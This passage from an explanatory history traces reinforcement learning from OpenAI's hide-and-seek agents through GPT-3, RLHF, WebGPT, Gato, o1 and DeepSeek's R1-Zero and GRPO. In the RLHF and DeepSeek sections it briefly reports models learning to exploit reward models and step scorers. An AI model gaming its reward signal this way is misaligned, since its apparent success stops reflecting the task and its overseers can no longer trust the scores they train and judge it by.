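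The competition became the arms race that Sutskever had described, and it created a curriculum that nobody had designed. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and walls. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, which the researchers had not known was possible. The hiders responded by locking up the boxes too.

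OpenAI then gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world, such as remembering how many objects had passed out of sight, or arranging boxes according to a plan. It compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first explored the world while being rewarded for novelty. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster or did better in three of the five tasks. The researchers suspected that the agents had mainly reused their ability to perceive the world, and that skills such as building were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to help with other tasks.

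These results showed some transfer, but they were weak support for the idea that an arms race would lead to general intelligence. The new tasks used the same objects and physics as the old game, and hundreds of millions of games gave the agents only a modest advantage. DeepMind's XLand agents later transferred much more successfully, after training on hundreds of thousands of different games instead of one.

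### Whether reward is enough

Around 2020, researchers disagreed about what these successes and failures meant. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, an essay on a blog at the Technion in Israel, Tessler argued that the field had dealt with most of the problems Alex Irpan had described two years earlier. Tessler wrote that algorithms needed less experience, could learn from stored data and failed less often because of unlucky starting numbers. Tessler considered deep RL to work if agents consistently found good solutions to complex problems.

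Mannor applied a stricter standard in *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, on the same blog. He wanted systems that could explain their decisions, cope with changing conditions, recognize when they were performing badly, fit into larger products that engineers could test, and improve with more data and computing power. In his view, work on Go and Dota 2 had made progress only on the last of these. He described optimists who thought success in games meant it was time to find a new research area, and pessimists who thought RL worked only with huge amounts of data and when agents could practise on the test itself. So far, he wrote, there was "no indication that the pessimists are wrong".

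Much of the disagreement was about what "works" should mean. Tessler was mostly discussing simulated control tasks, and he admitted that it was often unclear whether a new algorithm was better or just more carefully tuned. His claim that agents could now generalize to unfamiliar settings was more doubtful, since the OpenAI robot hand he cited had usually failed to finish a full Rubik's Cube sequence. Mannor's pessimism was accurate for most practical uses at the time, although reinforcement learning later had a clear success on a real machine, the tokamak.

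David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton restated the optimistic position in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They proposed that perception, language, social skills and other abilities could emerge in an agent that maximizes reward in a sufficiently rich environment. To avoid hunger, for instance, a squirrel has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels. They argued that because each ability doesn't need a separately designed goal, a powerful enough reinforcement learner might lead to general intelligence.

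Some critics objected to the reward itself. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that people and animals balance several goals at once, and that a single number loses information an agent may need when its priorities change. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Precup and Singh co-wrote, proved that the usual kind of reward cannot express some simple tasks. Suppose an agent may press a red or blue button in each of two rooms, but must press the same colour in both. If the reward depends only on the current room and button, any reward that makes both colours equally good in each room also makes it acceptable to mix them. An agent could avoid this particular problem by including its earlier choice in the current state.

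A more practical objection is that an ability may be useful for earning reward but take too long to learn. An agent on the web would benefit from knowing English, but it could not realistically learn English by clicking at random. Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about how much experience their agent would need. Writing the year after OpenAI released GPT-3, they also thought that learning from large collections of existing data would probably be enough only for problems already largely solved in that data.

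## The turn to pretrained language models, 2018 to 2022

An agent cannot learn English by clicking at random, but people had already written an enormous amount of English text, which contained much of what they know about subjects such as flights, websites and chemistry. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI found that networks trained only to predict the next word of such text acquired a wide range of abilities, and that larger networks acquired more. By the end of 2022, the most general AI systems were language models, and reinforcement learning had become a short final stage of their training.

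### Predicting the next word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training (called pretraining when other training follows) takes a real passage, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to reduce

loss = −log p(next token | earlier tokens)

averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent, and 4.6 if it gave it 1 per cent. The text itself supplies the right answer, so this kind of training needs no labels, simulator or reward.

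Grammar is enough to predict many tokens, but others depend on knowledge. A model predicts what follows "ethanol boils at" better if its parameters somehow store the number. It predicts a worked sum better if it can add, and a guide to changing a flight better if it has learned the usual order of the steps. Nobody has to list these skills in advance, because improving any of them lowers the same loss.

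OpenAI's first GPT, of June 2018, had about 100 million parameters and learned from some 7,000 unpublished books. It still needed fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples of each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI tested it without fine-tuning, and it correctly answered only 4 per cent of the questions in one standard set.

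In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and other OpenAI researchers gave a reason to keep going. They had trained many language models of different sizes and found that, given enough text and computation, the loss followed a smooth curve:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore has a loss about 16 per cent lower. Such regularities are called scaling laws. They let a laboratory estimate what a much larger training run would achieve before paying for it, which was hard to do in reinforcement learning, where the same program could succeed or fail depending on its random starting numbers.

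Kaplan's group also estimated that training text needed to grow only as N^0.74, so a model ten times larger would need about 5.5 times as much. Irpan's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020) compares this with a 2017 study that implied a factor of about 25 for language, and attributes the difference to the computing budget. Kaplan's group had assumed a fixed budget, which favoured stopping a large model's training early, while the earlier researchers had trained each model until it stopped improving. DeepMind revised the rule in 2022, finding that text and parameters should grow at about the same rate. The exponents were therefore uncertain, but larger models kept improving.

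### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The table compares it with its predecessors. CoQA tests how well a model answers questions about a passage, with scores from 0 to 100 based on how much its answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | CoQA score without task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 0.1 billion | About 7,000 books | Not reported |
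| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes | 55 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 570 gigabytes | 81.5 |

Users specified a task in the text they gave the model to continue. To translate "bread" into French, someone could type "dog = chien, house = maison, bread =", and the most likely next word was "pain". Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. The examples changed the model's predictions for that text but not its parameters, so the same network could then do a different task.

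On TriviaQA, a trivia test, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent right with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one worked example and 71.2 per cent with as many as fitted in its input. The last score was higher than those of comparable systems fine-tuned for the test. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word after seeing one definition. It was weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and at some reading tests. Some test questions had probably appeared in its training text, though Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference on most tests.

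For general agents, the most important thing about these abilities was that they grew with model size. Brown and colleagues found that, on average across 42 tests, adding examples to the prompt helped large models more than small ones. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that the ability to do new tasks from a few examples was mostly absent in GPT-2. OpenAI produced this ability by training a similar but more than 100 times larger model on more text, without designing a method for any of the tasks.

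According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the GPT-3 paper first met "much scoffing" about the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on tests. People became more enthusiastic that summer, when they could try the model themselves. In July one user showed GPT-3 producing the code for a web page layout from a plain description.

### How much each kind of training can teach

Information theory offers one way to compare learning from text with learning from rewards. A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an agent succeeds with probability p, then learning whether it succeeded provides, on average,

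H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than one, and it reaches one only when p is 50 per cent. If a language model gave the actual next token a probability of q, then seeing that token provides −log₂ q bits, which has no upper limit.

The difference is greatest at the start of training. A language model that guesses blindly among 50,000 tokens gets about 16 bits of information from each token it is shown. An agent that succeeds once in a trillion attempts gets almost none from each attempt, because failure is almost certain.

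The table compares the flight-booking task, which has 12 steps and one final reward, with a sentence of 12 tokens. It assumes that each step is an independent choice and that a well-trained language model still gets about 3 bits of information from each token, an estimate from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

| Learner | Most it can learn from one attempt or sentence |
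|---|---|
| Agent, 10% chance of a right choice at each step | 0.00000000004 bits |
| Agent, 50% chance | 0.003 bits |
| Agent, 60% chance | 0.02 bits |
| Agent, 90% chance | 0.9 bits |
| Untrained language model | About 190 bits |
| Well-trained language model | About 36 bits |

Reinforcement learning provides less information per token than pretraining, and the difference grows as tasks get longer. A reward at the end of 10,000 tokens of reasoning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 bits per token in pretraining.

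Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had made a similar comparison in December 2016, ten months before AlphaGo Zero. He told a machine-learning conference that if intelligence was a cake, learning without labels was the bulk of it, supervised learning was the icing and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He estimated that reinforcement learning provided a few bits of information for some attempts, while predicting video could provide millions of bits per example. His proportions fit the language models of 2022 well, although he had been thinking largely of video. He later became a leading critic of the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence.

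But some bits are more useful than others. The three-day AlphaGo Zero run produced 4.9 million game results, which is at most 4.9 million bits about who wins at Go, or roughly 600 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, a language model could get as many bits from about a dozen novels, but they would not make it superhuman at any task. AlphaGo Zero's bits were all about winning at Go, and its search could work out far more from the rules. Much of what a language model learns from a web page, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of very little use. The Oxford essay raises this objection to its own argument, and adds that the figures are only upper limits on what a system can learn. Designers can also raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit.

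Counting bits therefore cannot predict how capable a system will become, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why reinforcement learning later worked so well on language models. The count is much better at explaining why reinforcement learning struggles with an untrained network. A network learns most from text when it knows nothing, but it learns most from a final reward when it already succeeds about half the time. The Oxford essay also suggests that the difference is mainly in breadth. Reinforcement learning can develop one skill very far, while text covers almost every subject people have written about.

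### A short finishing stage

GPT-3 was difficult to use because it had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the inventor of PPO, said on the TalkRL podcast that GPT-3 had "blown [him] away" and that he then saw making language models useful as the next frontier. He was still interested in reinforcement learning, but working on games had made it easy to overlook where rewards come from. Outside a simulator, people usually have to judge what the system did.

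OpenAI's solution was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score r such that

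chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so an answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73 per cent of the time. Finally, PPO trained the language model to maximize

reward = r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model that had only imitated the contractors, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. AlphaStar had used the same kind of penalty to stay close to human play. Here it also discouraged the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

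Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. Training it to imitate the contractors took another 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. The effect on users was disproportionately large, since the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

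OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It argues that the training could teach the model little new, because it used less than 2 per cent of the computation and data of pretraining. InstructGPT's behaviour fits this account. It often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both made up a tiny part of the data used in this training, so it must have relied on what it had learned in pretraining. Human judgement was an imperfect reward, though. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there were many theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging arose partly because they had told the contractors to favour humility.

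In December 2021 OpenAI had also returned to the web with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search, click on links, scroll and quote from pages before it wrote an answer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) calls the pretrained model "crucial" because it could already read a page and combine information from several sources. The model had never seen the browser commands, so it had to learn them from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Schulman told TalkRL that World of Bits had been "way too early", partly because its agents had to read web pages from pixels.

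The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers and trained a reward model on most of them. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced a model whose answers people preferred to those of the purely imitating model 58 per cent of the time. A simpler method, in which the imitating model wrote 64 answers and the reward model chose one, raised that figure to 68 per cent. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this worked partly because the model could visit many more websites and judge afterwards which information was useful. Adding reinforcement learning to this method brought no significant benefit, so they left it out of the main system. People preferred that system's answers to those of the human demonstrators in 56 per cent of comparisons.

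WebGPT did less than World of Bits had attempted. It read pages as text and could not operate most interactive sites, such as those for booking flights. But it worked on the real web with about 6,000 demonstrations, while DeepMind's agent for toy web pages needed 2.4 million.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, having trained it with almost the same procedure as InstructGPT but on a newer model. OpenAI did not publish what share of ChatGPT's training computation went to reinforcement learning.

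### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind combined the two lines of research in Gato, presented in May 2022. The network used the same parameters to play Atari games, describe images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Most earlier systems had trained a separate network for each game, so Gato was much closer to what people had hoped for in 2017, although it did not learn by trial and error.

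Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, explain that they turned every kind of data into tokens. A button press became a whole number, a joint's movement became one of 1,024 levels, and an image became a row of small squares. The network then learned to predict the next token, with

loss = −Σ m × log p(token | earlier tokens)

where m is 1 for text and for the agent's actions, and 0 for what the agent observed. It therefore learned to copy behaviour much as GPT-3 had learned to copy text.

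Gato was a single network that learned by imitating recorded behaviour, most of it from specialist agents that had each been trained on one task or group of tasks by reinforcement learning. The recordings covered 63 million attempts at games and control tasks and made up 85 per cent of the data Gato processed in training. The rest was text and images.

Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, because it had to run fast enough to control a robot. On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, it scored at least halfway from random play to the specialists' level. It matched or beat the average person on 23 Atari games. An equally large network trained only on Atari did so on 44, so sharing a small network among many tasks apparently hurt performance.

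Reed and colleagues then tested transfer by keeping four tasks out of the training data. They gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each task and compared it with networks that had seen less data or none.

| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | Training on everything helped most; text and images alone gave no benefit |
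| Assemble parts with a simulated robot arm | Training on everything helped most, by a smaller margin; text and images alone made results worse |
| Gather apples in a 3D world | Other tasks in the same world were enough; text and images also helped |
| Atari Boxing | No benefit; a network that started from random parameters seemed to do better |

Knowing dozens of Atari games did not help Gato learn Boxing, and the researchers suspected that Boxing looked too different from the other data. Transfer worked better on a real robot that had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained on those demonstrations alone.

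Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, wrote on Twitter that month, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Gato improved steadily with size, but the largest of its three versions was much smaller than GPT-3, and the transfer results did little to support his claim. DeepMind used the same approach in *RoboCat* (2023), a robot system that learned new tasks from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations each. *Is Imitation All You Need?* (2023) found that a network trained by imitation alone, as Gato was, reached half the expert score on 13 of 45 robot-arm tasks, while one trained in two phases did so on 39.

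### The missing prior

Shunyu Yao, a researcher on language agents who had joined OpenAI, gave the best-known explanation of this history in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. For decades, he writes, researchers worked mainly on algorithms. OpenAI then saw that environments mattered too, which led to Universe and World of Bits, but skills still did not carry over between domains. Yao argues that the missing piece was priors, which came from pretraining on language, "in a way totally unrelated from RL".

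In 2019 Yao fine-tuned GPT-2 to play text adventure games, but it still needed millions of steps of practice for a single game, and its skill did not transfer to new games. Language pretraining had given it good priors for conversation but much weaker ones for acting. Yao concluded that people do well in an unfamiliar game because they think before they act. A player might reason that a dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that the locked chest may contain one.

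Yao therefore proposed letting an agent write out its thoughts as an extra kind of action. In classical reinforcement learning this looks like a mistake, since it adds endless options that change nothing in the game. He compares it to hiding a prize in one of two boxes and then adding an infinite number of empty ones. Writing out thoughts can work for a language model because pretraining has already taught it which thoughts tend to be useful.

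The record mostly supports him. Agents that started with no prior failed on the web and in StarCraft, while WebGPT, which had one, succeeded on part of the web problem. But useful priors also came from sources other than text. AlphaStar and VPT got theirs from recordings of people playing, and XLand's agents acquired reusable habits through reinforcement learning alone, although only for one simulated world. All these cases fit the narrower claim that reinforcement learning did not supply priors broad enough for the real world.

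Text may not provide the best possible prior. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) argues that predicting text ties a model's reasoning to what it has memorized. As evidence, it reports that models that easily solved simple problems in common programming languages did much worse on the same problems in obscure ones. OpenAI's o1, which had extra reinforcement learning, did best but also struggled. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and nobody has yet built a comparably general agent by starting with rewards.

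### Who changed their minds, and when

Alex Irpan, whose 2018 essay had described the failures of deep reinforcement learning, published new forecasts in August 2020. He defined artificial general intelligence as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work.

| Chance that AGI exists | Irpan's forecast in 2015 | Irpan's forecast in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | By 2045 | By 2035 |
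| 50% | By 2050 | By 2045 |
| 90% | By 2070 | By 2070 |

He wrote that the exact years came from "a gut feeling", but he gave specific reasons. Over five years, learning without labels had improved much faster than he expected, deep reinforcement learning a little faster, and transfer learning more slowly. He had expected progress to stall because people could not label ever larger datasets, and he saw the same problem in reinforcement learning, where somebody has to define the reward and check that the system is not cheating. GPT-3, however, had learned from text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence. He also raised his estimate of how much of the remaining progress would come from computing power, from 50 to 65 per cent.

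Irpan still thought that learning without labels might be much harder outside language, and he guessed that giving GPT-3 any kind of agency would be far harder than it sounded. He was still too pessimistic about agency, since WebGPT appeared 16 months later.

Others changed their minds at different times. Jack Clark had expected in 2016 that environments would matter more than fixed datasets. In 2021 he and Miles Brundage helped write *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, a report on a workshop. The workshop's participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. By 2022 Schulman expected AI to do most jobs better than people in "five years or so".

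Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the success of scaling had surprised almost everyone. Five years earlier, he said, he might have expected language models to need another algorithmic breakthrough before they could form concepts. Silver and his co-authors remained confident in reward through 2021. Rodney Brooks wrote in January 2021 that 2020 was "not actually a year of any surprises".

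Researchers as a group reacted late. In the 2016 survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. When the survey's organizers asked again in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3, the date was still about 2060. In the autumn of 2023, with ChatGPT almost a year old, it was 2047. The comparison is rough because the surveys reached different people and the 2023 survey drew on more conferences. The answers also depended heavily on the question. In 2023 the same researchers put the automation of all jobs at 2116, about 70 years after the date they gave for machines doing every task better. Still, the 13-year shift between the last two surveys, after almost no change in the previous six years, suggests that more researchers changed their minds because of ChatGPT than because of the GPT-3 paper.

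### Whether reinforcement learning had failed

OpenAI's projects ended for different reasons. World of Bits failed, and according to Schulman OpenAI "kind of abandoned it for a few years". Language models cannot have caused that, because good ones did not exist yet. The Dota project succeeded, but its agent could do nothing except play Dota. The robotics team was still making progress when OpenAI closed it in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper. Zaremba said that other research offered a faster route to general intelligence, so this is the clearest case of work on text displacing another project because it produced results sooner.

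DeepMind continued its reinforcement learning research while also training large language models. It presented XLand in 2021, and AlphaTensor and the tokamak controller in 2022. OpenAI stopped working on games but kept using PPO.

Nobody settled the matter by training a general agent from scratch with as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-3. By OpenAI's estimates, though, AlphaGo Zero had used about half as much as GPT-3, and it was a superhuman player of only one game. GPT-3 was mediocre at most things, but it could attempt almost any task that a person could put into words, and customers were already paying to use it. Reinforcement learning still worked where it had worked before, but it had failed to produce systems that could do many different tasks. Once another method did, laboratories that wanted general systems had little reason to keep waiting for reinforcement learning to produce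 them.

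## Reinforcement learning on top of language models, 2023 to 2026

Pretrained language models gave reinforcement learning the starting point it had lacked in web tasks and StarCraft. At first, laboratories used reinforcement learning only to finish a model's training, with rewards based on human rankings. From 2024, they also used it to train models for much longer on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results or code that must pass tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

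### o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI introduced its model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). The model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning, and found that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time to think about each problem. One of its tests was the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the best American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 9 per cent of the 2024 problems in one attempt, and 13 per cent when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used. The figures for o1 were 74 and 83 per cent.

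The improvement varied by subject. On graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 93 per cent in physics, compared with GPT-4o's 60, but 69 per cent in biology, compared with 62. On some language tasks, people did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI gave few details of the training, and the two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

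In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much cleaner comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. They applied reinforcement learning to it directly, without first training it on human examples of reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. A short prompt told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to that format, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. The researchers did not use a second network to score the model's output, because they had seen models learn to exploit such networks in long training runs.

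Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The total was about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The model's answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
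|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 89.0% | 89.1% |

Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the AIME score to 86.7 per cent. No other score in the table rose nearly as much. Rewarding correct mathematics and code does not teach a model facts about the world, so the model probably did better on factual questions by making better use of facts it had already learned. R1-Zero was also awkward to use. It sometimes mixed Chinese and English in the same piece of reasoning, and it scored only 47 per cent on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 86 per cent for the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3.

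### The group-relative update

The basic rule of reinforcement learning compares each result with a forecast from a value function. For a language model, the value function would usually be a second network about as large as the first, and it would have to predict from a half-finished text whether the final answer will be right. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), avoids this. The model attempts the same question several times, and the program compares each attempt with the others:

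A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is the attempt's own reward. Training then uses A in a formula like PPO's. If A is positive, it raises the probability of every token in the attempt, and if A is negative, it lowers them all. DeepSeek also added a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, which it replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

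Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The table lists the values for other results.

| Right attempts out of 8 | A for each right attempt | A for each wrong attempt |
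|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalize |

A rare success has a large effect, and so does a rare failure. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. The starting model therefore determines which problems it can learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability

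1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is 93 per cent when p is 15.6 per cent, the base model's average on the AIME, and 1.6 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent. It is practically zero for an agent that clicks at random through a twelve-step booking.

DeepSeek's failures also show how much the starting model matters. Guo and colleagues first tried two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. The models' answers became longer but repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size was not the only factor, because another model with 7 billion parameters, which its developers had specialized in mathematics, rose to 22 per cent on the AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 8 per cent for the developers' own finished version.

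The "zero" in R1-Zero therefore means much less than it did in AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, some worked reasoning, and web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that this training enabled it to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. The specialized 7-billion-parameter model is useful evidence because it came out a month before o1, so it could not have learned o1's style of reasoning from the web.

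For smaller models, imitating a stronger model still worked better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47 per cent on the AIME. The same base model scored 73 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it only to copy solutions from R1, the finished version of its system.

### One reward for a whole answer

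R1-Zero's training rule, GRPO, is closer to the basic rule of reinforcement learning than to AlphaZero's method. AlphaZero's search corrected the network at every move, but GRPO gives every token in an answer the same value of A. If the model makes a mistake in a 10,000-token answer, then corrects it and reaches the right result, training makes the mistake more likely along with everything else in the answer. Only averaging over many attempts can separate the useful steps from the useless ones.

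In the 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Eric Jang explained how reinforcement learning on language models differs from AlphaGo's training. It usually treats a whole answer as a single action, whereas AlphaGo's training was ordinary supervised learning on improved labels. Those labels were unusually informative because the search gave a probability for every move instead of only naming the best one. Jang said the most important difference was that AlphaGo never had to start from a success rate of zero. A language model avoids this only if pretraining already lets it get some answers right.

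Laboratories would like to give language models a search like AlphaZero's, but the formula that guides that search depends on visiting the same move many times. A language model will almost never write the same step of reasoning twice, as Jang pointed out, so most steps would be visited only once. Judging an unfinished piece of reasoning is also harder than judging an unfinished game of Go.

DeepSeek tried tree search. It had the model divide its answers into steps, searched among possible steps with the help of a value network, and trained both the model and the value network on the solutions it found. The researchers limited the number of continuations from each step to keep the search manageable, but this could make the search get stuck on poor solutions. They also could not train a value network accurate enough for the model to keep improving. In another experiment, they used a network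 to score each step of the reasoning. But it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and a model trained against such a scorer learns to exploit it.

Jang thinks search may return, perhaps first in mathematics, where reasoning has a more rigid structure than in a business negotiation. Patel suggested that language models already do something similar within a single text when they try one approach, abandon it and try another. R1-Zero developed this behaviour with only a final reward. Imitating polished human solutions alone would have been less likely to teach it.

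### Whether training adds new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They had base models (pretrained, without reinforcement learning) and their trained versions attempt each problem many times. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved as its training continued.

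| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training greatly improved the model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt. But with 256 attempts, the base model solved more problems than the trained one, and the difference grew with further training. The trained model also overfitted, like OpenAI's CoinRun agents. Between steps 150 and 450, its first-attempt score rose by 16 points on its training problems and by 3 points on new ones.

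The researchers found the same pattern in other models and in programming and visual reasoning. Given many attempts at the 30 AIME problems of 2024, one base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems from another test, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They concluded that training had made existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. Imitating a stronger model, in contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

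Yue and colleagues call the base model's prior a "double-edged sword". It makes the first successes possible, but attempts that differ greatly from what the base model would write are usually nonsense and receive no reward. Training therefore mostly reinforces what the model was already likely to write. AlphaGo Zero had no such prior limiting it, and it could explore without one because Go has few enough moves.

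The finding matters less for practical use than it may seem. A model that is right once in 256 attempts is not much help unless something can identify the right attempt. On long tasks, reliability is itself an ability, because small gains at each step multiply. Yue and colleagues also used fairly small public models and short training, so they left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model.

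ProRL, a project at Nvidia, soon reported that about 2,000 steps of training could widen the range of problems a model solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) made a similar claim for training that follows a planned order of difficulty. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the same models could show either this widening or the effect Yue and colleagues had found. They trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. The effect Yue and colleagues had found was the most common result, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the base models rarely succeeded, training raised one model's first-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its score with 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

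Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies the models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7 per cent of its answers followed a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. One programming task was to find places where two patterns occur close together. The base model compared every pair of occurrences in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster method, binary search, in 11 of its 16. Binary search may not have been new to the model, because a sample of 16 answers would miss a strategy that the base model used 2 per cent of the time more often than not.

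They also model mathematically how training can help with some tasks and hurt with others. Under simplified assumptions, reinforcement learning removes strategies that the training problems do not favour and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the rest. Suppose a base model uses strategies X, Y and Z with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the training problems favour X and Y equally. After training, it uses X 62.5 per cent of the time, Y 37.5 per cent and Z never. It then does better at tasks that need X or Y and fails at those that need Z.

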